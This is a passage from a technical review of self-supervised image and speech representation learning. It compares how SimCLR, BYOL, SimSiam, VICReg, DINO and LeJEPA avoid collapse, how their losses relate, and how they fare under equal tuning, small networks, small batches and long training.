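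Tasks unlike the training data are closer to what Balestriero and LeCun have in mind. Das and Chaudhari also tested their ImageNet encoders on textures, galaxies, aerial scenes and three kinds of medical image. With ViT-B/16 and 100 epochs of training, LeJEPA and PolarReg both averaged 69.5% over the six datasets, although PolarReg was 3.4 points better on ImageNet. The choice between the two targets seems to matter little for such tasks.

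Another argument for the Gaussian comes from information theory. VICReg's penalties raise an upper limit on the embeddings' entropy, and Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) show in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* that the entropy equals this limit if the embeddings are exactly isotropic Gaussian. They study world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions, and prove that under the same condition the training loss is a valid bound in active inference, a theory in which agents act to avoid surprising observations. The result depends on SIGReg achieving this distribution, but the paper contains no experiments, and the participation ratios above suggest that real encoders fall short of it.

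### What "by construction" means for finite batches

Balestriero and LeCun write that LeJEPA "eliminates collapse by construction". This is exactly true in an idealised case. With unlimited slices and images, SIGReg reaches its minimum only if the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian, which rules out collapse. But a real training run uses a few hundred images per step and balances SIGReg against the invariance term.

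Finite batches shift the minimum slightly. Balestriero and LeCun show that the expected statistic contains an extra term proportional to $1/N$. This term is zero for a constant output, so it favours embeddings that are a little too concentrated. For Gaussian embeddings, the best variance is about $1 - 2/(N-2)$ instead of 1. That is roughly 0.86 for a batch of 16 but 0.992 for a batch of 256, so the bias is harmless at ordinary batch sizes. Missing dimensions are a more serious problem, since rank-48 batches pass the test at a batch size of 256.

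Complete collapse can still happen. Das and Chaudhari report that some of their runs collapsed with SIGReg, and some with the plain length and direction penalties. A collapse began with an update whose gradient had an ordinary size but which moved the embeddings far from the target distribution. The penalty then amplified the change within a few steps, and the change in the weights per step grew to 12 to 20 times its median. Limiting each step to twice the recent median prevented every collapse they observed. PolarReg needed no such limit at its default settings, but it collapsed when they reduced its step size for directions from 2 to 0.5, because the targets were then too close to counter the pull of the invariance term.

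## Whether the different methods do the same thing

BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg score within about a percentage point of each other on ImageNet, although their losses look unrelated. Several researchers have argued that the methods do the same thing in different ways.

There are two separate arguments that these methods are related. The first is that decorrelating the channels of an embedding is the same operation as pushing different images apart, which would make Barlow Twins and VICReg closely related to SimCLR. The second is that a predictor and a stop-gradient also decorrelate the channels, although the loss has no term for decorrelation, which would make BYOL and SimSiam closely related to VICReg. The second argument needs much stronger assumptions.

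### Separating images and decorrelating channels

*On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares two penalties on the embedding matrix $Z$, which has one row per image and one column per channel. The first, $L_{\text{images}}$, is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of $ZZ^\top$, which are the inner products between the embeddings of different images. The second, $L_{\text{channels}}$, is the same sum for $Z^\top Z$, whose off-diagonal entries are the inner products between different channels. Contrastive methods keep $L_{\text{images}}$ small, and decorrelating methods keep $L_{\text{channels}}$ small.

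The sum of all squared entries of $ZZ^\top$ is the trace of $ZZ^\top ZZ^\top$. Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change its trace, so this equals the trace of $Z^\top Z Z^\top Z$, which is the sum of all squared entries of $Z^\top Z$. The two matrices therefore have the same total, and only their diagonals differ. With $z_i$ for the rows of $Z$ and $c_j$ for its columns, this gives

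$$L_{\text{images}} + \sum_i \lVert z_i \rVert^4 = L_{\text{channels}} + \sum_j \lVert c_j \rVert^4$$

The table works this out for two images and two channels.

| Embeddings of the two images | $L_{\text{images}}$ | $L_{\text{channels}}$ | Sum over rows | Sum over columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

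The first two rows both show complete collapse. The penalty between images is 2 in both, but the penalty between channels is 0 when the constant vector lies along an axis, because a channel that is always zero does not correlate with any other. VICReg also subtracts each channel's average before computing its covariance penalty, so that penalty is 0 whichever way the constant vector points, and only the variance term penalizes the collapse.

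The two penalties agree if the lengths of rows and columns are fixed. Suppose every one of $N$ images has an embedding of length one and all $d$ channels are equally strong. Then

$$L_{\text{images}} = L_{\text{channels}} + \frac{N^2}{d} - N$$

The penalty between images and the penalty between channels differ by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. For 4,096 images and 256 channels, the constant is 61,440. The penalty between images can't fall below that, because 4,096 vectors can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions.

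Real methods fix either the length of each image's embedding, as SimCLR does, or the spread of each channel, as Barlow Twins does, but not both. For embeddings of length one, Garrido and colleagues prove that the sum over columns lies between $N^2/d$ and $N^2$. The collapsed pair at (1, 0) reaches the upper limit, while in the trained networks they examined the sum was less than ten times the lower limit.

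The identity also holds only approximately for SimCLR's own loss. The loss keeps falling as the similarity between two unrelated images drops below zero, whereas a squared penalty is smallest at zero. But with unlimited negatives, SimCLR spreads the embeddings evenly over a sphere, where the similarity of two unrelated images averages zero and has a variance of $1/d$ for $d$-dimensional embeddings. Replacing the similarities in SimCLR's loss with their absolute values changed ImageNet accuracy only from 68.6% to 68.7%.

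Garrido and colleagues turned VICReg into SimCLR in steps to test whether the choice between comparing images and comparing channels matters in practice. At each step, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and a linear classifier alongside it.

| Loss | What changes from the row above | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | | 68.1% |
| VICReg-exp | Logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the sum of squared covariances | 68.0% |
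| VICReg-ctr | Penalties act on images instead of channels | 67.9% |
| SimCLR, original settings | More negative pairs | 66.3% |
| SimCLR, tuned | Temperature of 0.15, new learning rate, VICReg's projector | 68.6% |

Comparing images instead of channels lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. SimCLR did worse because of its settings, and partly because of a bug in popular implementations that divided its gradients by the number of GPUs. After 1,000 epochs, a version of SimCLR that standardises each channel reached 72.6%, compared with 73.3% for VICReg. The original SimCLR result was 69.3%.

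Tuning also reduced VICReg's known weakness with narrow embeddings. With 256 channels, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 61.4% with better settings, and to 65.0% with a larger projector as well. The larger projector added 3.5 to 4 points to both VICReg and VICReg-ctr, far more than the choice between comparing images and comparing channels did. For the one encoder and one dataset tested, these results support the identity well, and the features of the different methods also correlated strongly with one another.

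### What the best embeddings look like

Similar penalties could still lead to different solutions. *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) derives the embeddings that minimise each loss if the network can assign any embedding to any view.

They treat the training data as a graph. Every view is a node, and a link joins the two views of a positive pair. The matrix $G$ has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix that counts each node's links. The invariance term is then

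$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(Z^\top (D - G)\, Z\big)$$

*Laplacian eigenmaps*, an older method, minimises this expression while requiring every channel to have variance one and no two channels to correlate. It places the nodes of a graph in space so that linked nodes lie close together. VICReg solves exactly the same problem if its two penalties are turned into strict constraints.

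With penalties instead of constraints, the solution depends on the weights. Balestriero and LeCun replace VICReg's hinge with a squared penalty and give the variance and covariance terms the same weight $\alpha$. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the invariance term. The best embedding has variance

$$1 - \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\,\ell$$

along an eigenvector of $D - G$ with eigenvalue $\ell$, or zero where this is negative.

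Suppose a dataset has one photograph of a dog and one of a car, with two views of each. One direction separates the dog from the car and has $\ell = 0$. Two others separate the two views of the same photograph and have $\ell = 2$. If $\gamma/\alpha$ is 0.1, these two directions keep a variance of 0.8, so two of the three dimensions encode only the alterations. If $\gamma/\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, their variance is zero, and only the difference between the dog and the car remains.

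According to Balestriero and LeCun, the embeddings of SimCLR and Barlow Twins must instead have the same rank as $G$ at the optimum. SimCLR corresponds to ISOMAP, which preserves distances across the whole dataset, while Laplacian eigenmaps preserve only neighbourhoods. Barlow Twins corresponds to canonical correlation analysis.

All the optima still arrange the images along the eigenvectors of $G$. They remain optimal under any rotation of the channels, which a linear probe can undo. Every method should therefore work if the positive pairs link exactly the images that count as the same in a later task. If they don't, Balestriero and LeCun recommend VICReg with a small invariance weight, because the additional dimensions may contain information required for the task.

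This equivalence is limited because many different solutions reach the same loss. On ImageNet each photograph is linked only to its own views, so the graph falls into more than a million separate pieces. There are then about as many directions with $\ell = 0$ as there are photographs, and an embedding with 8,192 channels can use any 8,192 of them at the same loss. In such a solution, photographs of two dogs need not be closer together than photographs of a dog and a car. The solution that training finds must therefore depend on the network and the alterations, which the theory leaves out. Balestriero and LeCun checked their formulas on artificial problems with a few hundred points, not on trained image encoders.

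### Two parts of the gradient

BYOL and SimSiam have no penalty on either matrix, so any equivalence has to come from how they are trained. Garrido and colleagues connect these methods to the identity only informally.

Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments refuted the claim that SimSiam's predictor supplies an average over views, looked for an equivalence between the methods in their gradients. They write each unit-length embedding as $z = o + r$, where $o$ is the batch average and $r$ is the remainder for that image. In complete collapse, $r$ is zero for every image.

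Let $z_2$ be the target in SimSiam and $p_2$ the predictor's output for the same view. Then

$$z_2 = p_2 + (z_2 - p_2)$$

Training towards $p_2$ alone would put the predictor on both branches, which causes collapse, so the difference $z_2 - p_2$ must be what prevents it. Zhang and colleagues split this difference into its batch average and the remainder, and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with one part or the other.

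| Part of the difference kept | Linear probe |
|---|---|
| Average and remainder | 66.6% |
| Remainder only | 66.2% |
| Average only | 48.1% |
| Neither | 1% |

The average part contains about −0.5 times the predictor's average output, so it pushes the outputs away from their common centre. They attribute the remainder's effect to decorrelation between channels.

SimCLR's gradient has the same two parts. Its pull on an embedding is proportional to

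$$z_2 - \sum_i \lambda_i z_i = z_2 - o - \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to one and are larger for images with similar embeddings. The term $-o$ pushes away from the centre. The last term points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of an explicit decorrelation penalty, especially at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.2. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the correlations stayed high throughout training and accuracy dropped sharply.

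Results with simplified predictors support the split. A predictor made of a single trainable bias, which can't mix channels, scored 49.8%, close to the 48.1% from the average part alone. The bias it learned pointed in almost the same direction as the average embedding. A predictor made of two linear layers, which can mix channels, scored 66.7%, against 66.9% for the usual nonlinear predictor.

The account is weaker where it calls the remainder "decorrelation", because the remainder evidently does different things in different losses. In a contrastive loss with one random negative per image, the remainder alone led to collapse, and the average part alone did better (47.4%) than both together (36.2%). In SimSiam, the remainder alone was almost enough. VICReg's covariance term certainly decorrelates, but it doesn't prevent collapse without the variance term. SimSiam's scaling to length one may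 explain part of the difference between SimSiam and VICReg, since VICReg can lower its covariance term by shrinking the embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse the gradient at the predictor's output, because the gradient that reaches the encoder through a nonlinear predictor is hard to write down. They conjecture that one part of the gradient favours collapse and the other opposes it, and they checked this by training on each part separately.

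### If the predictor approaches the identity

Liu, Suganuma and Okatani, in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles*, start from the linear models instead. Their encoder and predictor are linear, the loss is squared distance, and every input has length one. If $W$ is the predictor, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the embeddings (without subtracting the average) and $h$ the weight decay, they derive

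$$W^\top W = \Sigma + e^{-2ht}\,C$$

where $C$ depends only on the starting weights. This is a matrix version of the earlier result that weight decay ties the encoder's strength to the predictor's. After long training, $\Sigma$ equals $W^\top W$. If $W$ is also a multiple of the identity, the channels are uncorrelated and equally strong, which is what Barlow Twins and VICReg aim for.

The theory doesn't show that $W$ becomes a multiple of the identity. Liu and colleagues observed it in BYOL with a linear predictor on ImageNet, where $W$ became symmetric and nearly diagonal. Most of its eigenvalues approached one positive value and the rest approached zero. The zeros matter, because the matrix

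$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 and 0, but $W^\top W$ has the same four entries, so the two channels are copies of each other. The eigenvalues alone therefore don't establish decorrelation. A direct measurement is more convincing: on validation images, the correlation matrix of the features moved towards the identity during training for BYOL and SimSiam, as it did for Barlow Twins and VICReg.

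The derivation has another gap. It assumes that each embedding follows its own gradient, but in a linear network one update to the shared weights moves all embeddings. The two kinds of update match exactly only if different inputs are perpendicular.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues removed the stop-gradient and added a penalty that keeps $W^\top W$ close to the covariance. The first version reached 61.4% accuracy after 100 epochs on ImageNet. Partitioning the covariance and adjusting the weights raised accuracy to 67.3%, and widening the projector raised it to 69.0%. SimSiam reaches about 68% after 100 epochs.

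The constraint can thus replace the stop-gradient, but not on its own. A zero output with $W = 0$ satisfies both terms, so Liu and colleagues also standardise every channel, which by itself rules out a constant output. Their method decorrelated the features less than BYOL did, which suggests that BYOL's decorrelation has another cause as well.

Richemond and colleagues look for that cause in the predictor's geometry. The best linear predictor's output for a batch is the target matrix $T$ multiplied by $Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top$. The second matrix is an orthogonal projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. They infer that the predictor is also close to a projection, with eigenvalues near 0 or 1. In their ImageNet runs, the eigenvalues did cluster near 0 and 1, and the number near 1 grew during training.

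Richemond and colleagues compare BYOL to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance and avoids returning the same one twice by requiring them to be perpendicular. Some algorithms enforce this by taking a gradient step and then moving the result back to the nearest set of perpendicular unit vectors. Richemond and colleagues argue that BYOL's predictor and moving-average teacher together do roughly the same without extra computation, since a near-optimal predictor is almost a projection and a slow teacher makes it almost symmetric. As they expected, predictors trained with a faster-moving teacher ended up further from an orthogonal matrix.

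A predictor built to perform the orthonormalisation explicitly scored 66.7% after 100 epochs, about a point below a trained linear predictor. Adding 0.3 times the identity raised its score to about a point above the linear predictor's. The gain is consistent with the account but far from decisive, because these runs kept the teacher and the stop-gradient.

The step from the batch to the predictor holds only without view noise. In the one-weight example with $s = 0.25$, the best predictor is 0.8, which isn't a projection because its square is 0.64. Rescaling the largest eigenvalue to 1, as Richemond and colleagues do, doesn't fix this if the noise differs between directions. Their result that the predictor selects the same directions as PCA assumes no alterations and no moving average. SimSiam is another difficulty because it learns without a slow teacher to make the predictor symmetric.

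### A difference in rank between the two branches

DINO has no predictor, so an explanation based on the predictor can't cover every asymmetric method. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues therefore compare the outputs of the two branches, whatever makes them differ, in *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* (2023). They trained BYOL, SimSiam, DINO and SwAV (a clustering method that applies Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing to its targets) on CIFAR-10. In all four, the target branch's output had a higher effective rank than the online branch's, and the online branch's effective rank rose after the first epochs.

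They first asked what happens without any asymmetry. A network with identical branches that subtracts the average embedding from both has, for embeddings of length one, the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\,[z_1 \cdot z_2] - \mathrm{Var}(z) + 1$$

Centring therefore acts as a variance term. This network avoided complete collapse but used few dimensions and scored well below SimSiam. High variance doesn't require many dimensions, since points spread evenly around a circle have the largest possible variance but occupy only two. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the purpose of asymmetry is to prevent dimensional collapse.

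Their theory hypothesizes that the outputs of the two branches share eigenvectors, and that the online branch shrinks low-variance directions more than high-variance ones, acting as a *low-pass filter*. A predictor can be expected to do this because the best linear predictor multiplies each direction by the share of its variance on which two views agree, and noise of a given size lowers that share most in low-variance directions.

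Suppose noise adds a variance of 0.25 to one direction where images vary by 4 and to another where they vary by 0.25.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target | 4.25 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Factor applied by the best predictor | 0.94 | 0.50 | |
| Variance of the online output | 3.76 | 0.125 | 1.15 |

The loss pulls the online output towards the target, so it strengthens the directions that the predictor weakened. If gradient descent moves the outputs directly with a step size of 0.1, the variance of the online output rises by 0.1% in the strong direction and by 3% in the weak one, according to Zhuo and colleagues' formula. The rank of the online output therefore rises. Without a stop-gradient, training could also bring the two outputs together by lowering the target's rank.

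The evidence for DINO is experimental. Centring alone did not produce the required filter, but setting the teacher's temperature below the student's did, which is consistent with DINO collapsing without sharpening. One round of Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing was also enough to produce the filter.

The theory also suggested new methods. Zhuo and colleagues used fixed formulas to compute the filter from the singular values $\sigma$ of the embeddings, and applied it to either branch. The table compares these filters with a trained predictor.

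| SimSiam variant | CIFAR-100, 100 epochs | CIFAR-100, 400 epochs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained nonlinear predictor | 46.1% | 63.4% | 68.0% |
| Online filter $\log(1+\sigma)$ | 40.5% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| Target filter $\sigma^{-0.3}$ | 48.1% | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| Target filter $\sigma^{-1}$ | 51.1% | 61.9% | not tested |

The target filters learned faster at first but ended slightly behind. The filter $\sigma^{-1}$ whitens the target by making all its singular values equal, much as W-MSE whitens both branches. In this case, an asymmetric method and a regularised one differ by little more than a stop-gradient.

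The theory has three weak points. Zhuo and colleagues prove that the branches share eigenvectors, but only in Tian and colleagues' setting, where noise is proportional to the signal in every direction. In that setting, the best predictor multiplies every direction by the same factor, $1/(1+s)$, so the difference in rank disappears. They also prove that the online output gains rank, but not that the target does. If the target's rank stayed at 1.40 in the example, the online output's rank could not rise above 1.40. Finally, they restrict the filter hypothesis to designs that work well in practice, so a failed design can't count against it.

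### A missing term in a bound on information

Another line of argument starts from what the methods should optimise. Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, begin with a lower bound on the information that the embeddings of two views share, the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

$$I(z_1; z_2) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\,[T(z_1, z_2)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated}}\,\big[e^{T(z_1, z_2)}\big]$$

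Here $T$ is a score such as cosine similarity. The first average is over positive pairs and the second is over independently drawn views. A constant output scores 1 on every pair, so the bound is $1 - \log e = 0$. If positive pairs score 1 and unrelated views score 0, the bound is 1. The loss of BYOL and SimSiam corresponds to the first average alone, which is 1 in both of these examples.

SimCLR includes both parts of the bound. Sabby and colleagues derive a loss like Barlow Twins' by approximating the logarithm with the mean and variance of the scores and making some further assumptions. They propose that the predictor in BYOL and SimSiam replaces the missing logarithm, and they interpret the two gradient parts found by Zhang and colleagues as an approximation of that logarithm. Results with negative pairs support this. MoCo, which has a moving-average teacher and explicit negatives, gained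 only about one point from a predictor, and BYOL's predictor made almost no difference once its loss contained negative pairs.

The bound also gives the stop-gradient a role, because one way to raise a function of two networks is to improve one while holding the other fixed, and then swap. Sabby and colleagues prove that if the first average is a concave function of the weights and the gradient of the logarithm is no larger than $\varepsilon$, no such step lowers the bound by more than order $\varepsilon$. They acknowledge that deep networks aren't concave overall and call the result an idealised justification.

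The condition on $\varepsilon$ is the greater problem, because the logarithm is the part that penalises collapse. A drop of 0.0001 per step, which the theorem allows if $\varepsilon$ is of that size, would use up the whole gap between the useful solution and the constant one in 10,000 steps. This is compatible with SimSiam collapsing without its predictor, even though it still has its stop-gradient. The theorem therefore explains why alternating updates can be reasonable, but not why they avoid collapse.

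The term "shared information" also describes only loosely what the methods learn. In the one-weight example, $wx_1$ and $wx_2$ share the same information for every non-zero $w$. The size of an embedding and the correlation between its channels matter only through the chosen score $T$.

### Same minimum, same gradient or same path

Two methods can be equivalent in the sense that their losses have the same minimum. The results on SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg are mostly of this kind, and they hold only under particular normalisations and weights. BYOL and VICReg can't be equivalent in this sense, because a constant output minimises BYOL's loss but not VICReg's. We also can't compare VICReg's loss with some other loss that BYOL implicitly minimises, at least for squared distance, because Ponce and colleagues proved that updates with a stop-gradient generally don't follow the gradient of any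 loss.

Two methods can also push the embeddings in a similar direction at a given moment. Most of the evidence about BYOL and SimSiam supports this kind of similarity, including the gradient measurements and the correlation matrices that approach the identity. Halvagal and colleagues' result on implicit variance regularisation is similar evidence for linear predictors.

BYOL and VICReg can both push a direction outward and still produce different results. In the linear model with a weight decay of 0.1, BYOL's loss pushes a direction of strength 0.05 outward, but weight decay is stronger, so the direction shrinks to zero. VICReg's hinge also pushes outward, and its push hardly weakens, so the direction grows. A direction that starts at strength 0.3 grows under both methods.

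Experiments on real networks also suggest that the methods work differently. Barlow Twins benefits from a wide projector that lowers BYOL's accuracy, and the predictor and stop-gradient that keep BYOL from collapsing make Barlow Twins much worse. A researcher who switches methods can expect similar accuracy after tuning, but can't assume the old settings or safeguards against collapse will still work.

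## When each method fails: comparisons under equal conditions

On ImageNet, well-tuned versions of BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg perform about equally well. The differences grow when the network is very small, when some classes have few images, when training runs for very long, or when the inputs are not photographs. In these cases it is often hard to tell whether a method failed because of the new conditions or because its settings were not retuned for them.

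### Identical settings or equal tuning

A researcher can give every method identical settings, or give every method the same amount of tuning. The two approaches can produce opposite rankings.

Lepage and Dehak trained several methods to recognise speakers, using about 1.1 million recordings of 5,994 people. They report the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right speaker. Guessing gives 50%. They first trained DINO with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule as the other methods, then changed one setting at a time and kept each change.

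| Change | DINO's error rate |
|---|---|
| Shared settings | 19.24% |
| Weight decay | 20.01% |
| Learning rate that rises at first, then falls along a cosine curve | 10.47% |
| Different pooling in the encoder | 8.85% |
| More varied alterations of the sound | 7.00% |
| Finer frequency resolution in the input | 5.94% |
| Stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam | 6.04% |

They kept the last change because it improved a second error measure. The other methods reached 8.49% (MoCo), 9.05% (SimCLR), 11.33% (VICReg) and 11.82% (SwAV). DINO was therefore the worst of the five with the shared settings but the best with its own settings.

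Neither comparison is quite fair. The better pooling and finer input could help any method, but the other four did not get them. Lepage and Dehak report that such changes helped the others less, but they give no figures. DINO also processes more of each recording. Its student network takes two 4-second segments and four 2-second segments, 16 seconds in total, while the other methods use two 2-second segments. When DINO was also limited to two 2-second segments, its error rose to 14.53%, higher than that of any other method.

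Image experiments have the same problem because researchers usually match epochs rather than computation. For a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, LeJEPA's two large and six small crops make $2 \times 196 + 6 \times 36 = 608$ patches, or tokens, per photograph. The *S-JEPA* paper (2026) puts LeJEPA at about 2.5 times as many encoded tokens per image as the method it competes with. At that ratio, 100 epochs of LeJEPA require about as much encoding as 250 epochs of the other method. This weakens the earlier comparison in which LeJEPA matched I-JEPA with a third of the epochs, although LeJEPA's network there was also only half the size. Wu and colleagues used four large and six small crops, or 1,000 patches per photograph, in VISReg's 400-epoch runs.

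The ranking can also depend on the evaluation. With a ViT-B/16 trained for 400 epochs, VISReg trailed DINO on the ImageNet linear probe (75.7% against 78.2%) but was slightly ahead after fine-tuning on the labels (83.0% against 82.8%).

### Networks that are too small for their data

SimSiam works well with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet but much less well with a ResNet-18, which has about half as many weights. Li, Efros and Pathak traced the difference to partial dimensional collapse, which gets worse when the network is small relative to the dataset.

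Their measure of collapse adds up the singular values from largest to smallest and records what share of the total is reached after each one. The average of these shares is the area under the cumulative curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

For the singular values 3, 1, 0 and 0, the cumulative shares are 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area under their curve is 0.94. For 2, 2, 2 and 2, the area is 0.63. With many dimensions, it approaches 0.5 if all directions are equally strong, and it is 1 if only one direction remains. Combined with the loss, this area predicted SimSiam's probe accuracy well.

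In ordinary training, the network passes through the whole dataset repeatedly. Li, Efros and Pathak prevented the collapse by instead giving it the images in successive chunks, as if the data arrived over time. A mixture of the two schedules raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet by up to 18 points.

A possible reason comes from Yao and colleagues' minimal model, in which shared samples pull the classes together. A small network confuses more inputs, so its predictor has to compensate for a stronger pull.

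In *TinySSL*, Wilson (2026) trained a far smaller network on 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs. The network has 396,000 weights, few enough to run on a microcontroller.

| Training | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.0% | 33.4% |
| DINO | 3.9% | 30.0% |
| BYOL | 5.3% | 29.1% |
| SimCLR | 44.5% | 50.7% |
| Matching a frozen, larger DINO network | 61.7% | 61.9% |
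| Labels | 66.7% | 66.1% |

BYOL collapsed, as shown by its loss falling to zero within a few epochs. DINO's loss levelled off at once, which could mean that its outputs were uniform or that the network failed to train. Only the teacher's entropy would tell the two apart. Wilson concludes that fine-tuning works less well after pretraining with either method than from random weights, but the gap is smaller than the variation of about 5 points between runs that started from random weights.

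It is also unclear whether the network's size caused the failures. Wilson used the settings of the large-model versions and then tried three learning rates and three averaging rates for the teacher, none of which helped. He did not report varying DINO's teacher temperature or the speed and starting size of BYOL's predictor, which determine whether the linear models collapse. The projection head stayed at 3.15 million weights, eight times the size of the encoder. He also did not train a larger network with the same settings as a control. Halvagal and colleagues' BYOL reached 70.5% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, which has nearly 30 times as many weights as Wilson's encoder, but they used a different training recipe. The experiment shows that BYOL and DINO do not work at this size with settings taken from large models, though they might work with other settings. It did not include Barlow Twins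 or VICReg, so it can't show whether an explicit penalty would have prevented the collapse.

With a frozen teacher, a constant output no longer minimises the loss, but Wilson's approach needs a larger, already trained network. Accuracy also depended on the size of the student's projection head. Wilson's own version used a small head and reached 62.7% on CIFAR-100, a point more than the version in the table. When he pretrained on 130,000 ImageNet photographs instead and again tested on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 24.0% with the small head and 44.1% with the large one.

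### Batch size

Small batches reduce the accuracy of regularised methods about as much as they reduce SimSiam's, even though regularised methods estimate variances or correlations from each batch. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, SimSiam reached 66.1% accuracy with 64 images per batch, 68.1% with 256 and 64.0% with 4,096. Chen and He used plain stochastic gradient descent throughout. It performs poorly with very large batches even in supervised training, and they expect a specialised optimiser to help at 4,096.

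Wu and colleagues trained VISReg for 100 epochs with a ViT-B/16 and found a similar curve, with accuracy of 67.6% for batches of 128 images, 69.7% for 512 and 68.8% for 2,048. VICReg's accuracy fell 1.3 points when the batch shrank from 2,048 to 128 images, and LeJEPA's fell about two points from 256 to 128. The encoders differ, so only the sizes of the drops are comparable. BYOL's accuracy is nearly constant between 256 and 4,096 images, and Grill and colleagues attribute the drop below 256 to batch normalisation in the encoder.

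SIGReg may protect against collapse less well in small batches than accuracy suggests, because it already has trouble detecting missing dimensions at 256 images. *BRepJEPA* (Gkrispanis, Nousias and Borrmann, 2026) uses it with far fewer samples, training on computer-aided design (CAD) models of solid objects with 16 objects per batch. Because the faces of one object are not independent samples, the paper applies SIGReg to groups that contain one face or edge from each object.

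A group of 16 samples estimates the variance along a slice with an error variance of about $2/16 = 0.125$. That is 12 times the effect of losing 16 of 64 dimensions, so SIGReg could hardly detect such a loss in any one group. BRepJEPA also has a predictor, a stop-gradient and a moving-average teacher, and these may be preventing much of the collapse.

### Uneven and repetitive data

Wu and colleagues compared several methods on two difficult datasets. ImageNet-LT is a long-tailed version of ImageNet with 115,000 photographs, where some of the 1,000 classes have many images and others only a few. Galaxy10 contains 17,736 photographs of galaxies in ten classes. Wu and colleagues call it low-rank because it has few classes and much of each image is black sky. They trained a small vision transformer from scratch for 400 epochs on each dataset.

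| Method | ImageNet-LT, all classes | ImageNet-LT, rare classes | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISReg, shape penalty strengthened | 35.1% | 9.4% | 80.8% |
| VICReg | 33.1% | 8.5% | 79.9% |
| VISReg, equal weights | 32.1% | 8.5% | 80.5% |
| SIGReg | 32.0% | 7.9% | 80.5% |
| DINO | 5.1% | 0.2% | 73.5% |

VISReg's lead over the other regularised methods comes from tuning. Wu and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the weight between the penalties for scale, shape and centre. Results on both datasets were best when the shape penalty had four times the weight of each of the others. The same change lowered accuracy on an ordinary ten-class subset of ImageNet from 91.8% to 89.9%. The paper reports no such search for VICReg, which also has three weights. With equal weights, VISReg was a point behind VICReg on ImageNet-LT. The table suggests that all the regularised methods coped with these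 data, with small differences between them.

DINO's result is much worse but hard to interpret. Centring suits uneven classes badly, but this can't fully explain the result, because DINO scored only 12.2% even on the classes with many images, where the other methods scored above 51%. Wu and colleagues note that DINO performed poorly without careful tuning, and in speaker recognition a better learning-rate schedule alone halved its error. Results from an untuned DINO are therefore weak evidence of how well the method can handle uneven data, although needing so much tuning is a disadvantage when labelled data for checking the settings are scarce.

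### Loss of detail in long training

DINO can also deteriorate after a period of successful training. While developing DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues found that large networks trained on long schedules kept improving at classifying whole images, but their accuracy at segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, peaked early and then fell.

The reason is that the patch features, the vectors a vision transformer outputs for each small square of the image, degrade during training. Early on, the patches most similar to one on a dog's ear are other patches of the dog. Later the similarities become noisy, and unrelated patches elsewhere in the photograph match the ear just as well. Neither a linear probe on the whole image nor an effective rank computed from whole-image embeddings detects this.

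Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

$X_S$ contains the student's patch features for one image, one row per patch, each scaled to length one. The entries of $X_S X_S^\top$ are the similarities between all pairs of patches. $X_G$ contains the same patches' features from an earlier version of the teacher, saved while its patch features were still good. If two patches of the dog had a similarity of 0.8 in the earlier network and only 0.3 in the student, the term pulls the student's value back up.

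The term constrains only the similarities between features. The student could rotate all its features together without changing the term's value, so it can keep improving as a classifier. Siméoni and colleagues introduced the term after a million training steps, and it still repaired patch features that had degraded.

Gkrispanis and colleagues guard against a related loss of detail in CAD models. If the targets come only from the teacher's last layer, the encoder can drop local geometry that it doesn't need for the prediction. They average the teacher's features over all its layers, including the first, which still describes each face by itself. In their tests, this averaging contributed more than any other design choice.

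### Speech

Lepage and Dehak also changed one component at a time for all five methods. The table's second column of error rates shows results for training without added noise or reverberation. For the last column, they added a projector to the two contrastive methods, which normally have none in this study, and removed it from the other three.

| Method | Normal | No noise or reverberation | Projector added or removed |
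|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 9.05% | 23.11% | 10.91% |
| MoCo | 8.49% | 20.27% | 12.46% |
| SwAV | 11.82% | 30.29% | 13.07% |
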